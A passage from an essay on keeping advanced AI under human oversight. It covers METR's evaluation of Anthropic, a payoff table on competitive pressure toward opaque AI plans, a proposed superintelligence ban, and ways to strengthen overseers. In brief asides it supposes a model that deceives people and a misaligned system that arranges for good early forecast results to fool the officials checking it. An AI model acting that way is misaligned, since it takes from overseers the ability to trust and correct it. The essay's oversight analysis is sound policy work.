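A METR report from November, begun before Amodei's pledge and separate from it, shows what such access can achieve. Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview its staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have learned this without access, particularly about a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic redacted much of the report,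 and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's own account.

Evaluators also need tests that can measure the newest models. Chris Painter of METR warned that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in". Transformer's *Going in blind* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 became too capable for the company's cybersecurity tests in February 2026. Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

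Even good tests would cover only part of the problem. An evaluator at Anthropic might find that a model tends to deceive people, but wouldn't be there to check the advice it gave a finance ministry two years later.

### When a rival signs without reading

Competition is the strongest objection to nearly all of these proposals. Suppose two companies each choose between plans their managers can understand and better-performing plans that nobody can understand. The table shows what a company earns, depending on what its rival does. When both use opaque plans, occasional disasters hurt both.

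| The company uses | Rival uses readable plans | Rival uses opaque plans |
|---|---|---|
| Readable plans | £10 million | £6 million |
| Opaque plans | £13 million | £8 million |

Each company earns more with opaque plans, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose them and earn £8 million each, although they would earn £10 million each if both used readable ones.

A rule that binds both can solve this. If a regulator fines any company that uses opaque plans £4 million, those plans then earn £9 million or £4 million, and readable plans become the better choice in either case. Airlines don't gain an advantage by flying uncertified aircraft, because regulators would ground the aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want the developers of the riskiest AI systems to be responsible for showing that those systems are safe. But the regulator has to be able to tell which companies use opaque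 plans, and no regulator can fine a rival country.

If people have no reliable way to evaluate a superintelligence's decisions, the most direct solution is not to build one. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Bengio was among the signatories.

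A ban on superintelligence would also postpone its benefits, such as new medicines, possibly for decades. Governments would need to agree on what counts as superintelligence and detect anyone who builds it in secret, because a country that did so might gain a decisive lead. The ban would not cover less capable systems whose advice officials already struggle to evaluate.

No major government appears to have adopted such a ban. Trump has signalled he will leave AI companies to police themselves, Formosa Deportiva reports. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a much more modest step than a ban. In September he called for a global institution to oversee the industry independently of the companies, according to TVN24.

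### Raising the overseer

Helping people understand more requires less sacrifice than the other options. Competitors also have reasons to do it, because a company whose engineers can follow its AI system's designs will catch more mistakes than one whose engineers can't.

People could question an AI system's explanations. Bengio and colleagues want users of a Scientist AI to be able to ask why each part of an argument holds, as scientists do when they review each other's work. A second AI system from another company could help the user think of questions. Overseers could check that they have understood a plan, and not just been persuaded, by predicting what it implies in a new situation before asking the system.

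Cheap AI forecasts could help officials judge plans that take decades. A finance ministry could require anyone proposing a pension plan to state what should happen in its first two years, such as how many 64-year-olds will still be working, and buy AI forecasts of the same figures from several independent companies. If the forecasts differ from the plan's figures, officials know which assumption to examine. Good early results would give the ministry some evidence long before year thirty, but they wouldn't prove that the plan will work then, and a misaligned system could arrange for them.

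People can also learn concepts from machines, as the chess champions did from AlphaZero. Even if AI systems produce concepts faster than people can learn them, learning a few could be useful. In MONA's box experiment, the agent did what the researchers wanted more consistently when the approval it received reflected better foresight. Engineers who understand more of the grid could likewise approve good plans they would otherwise have to refuse.
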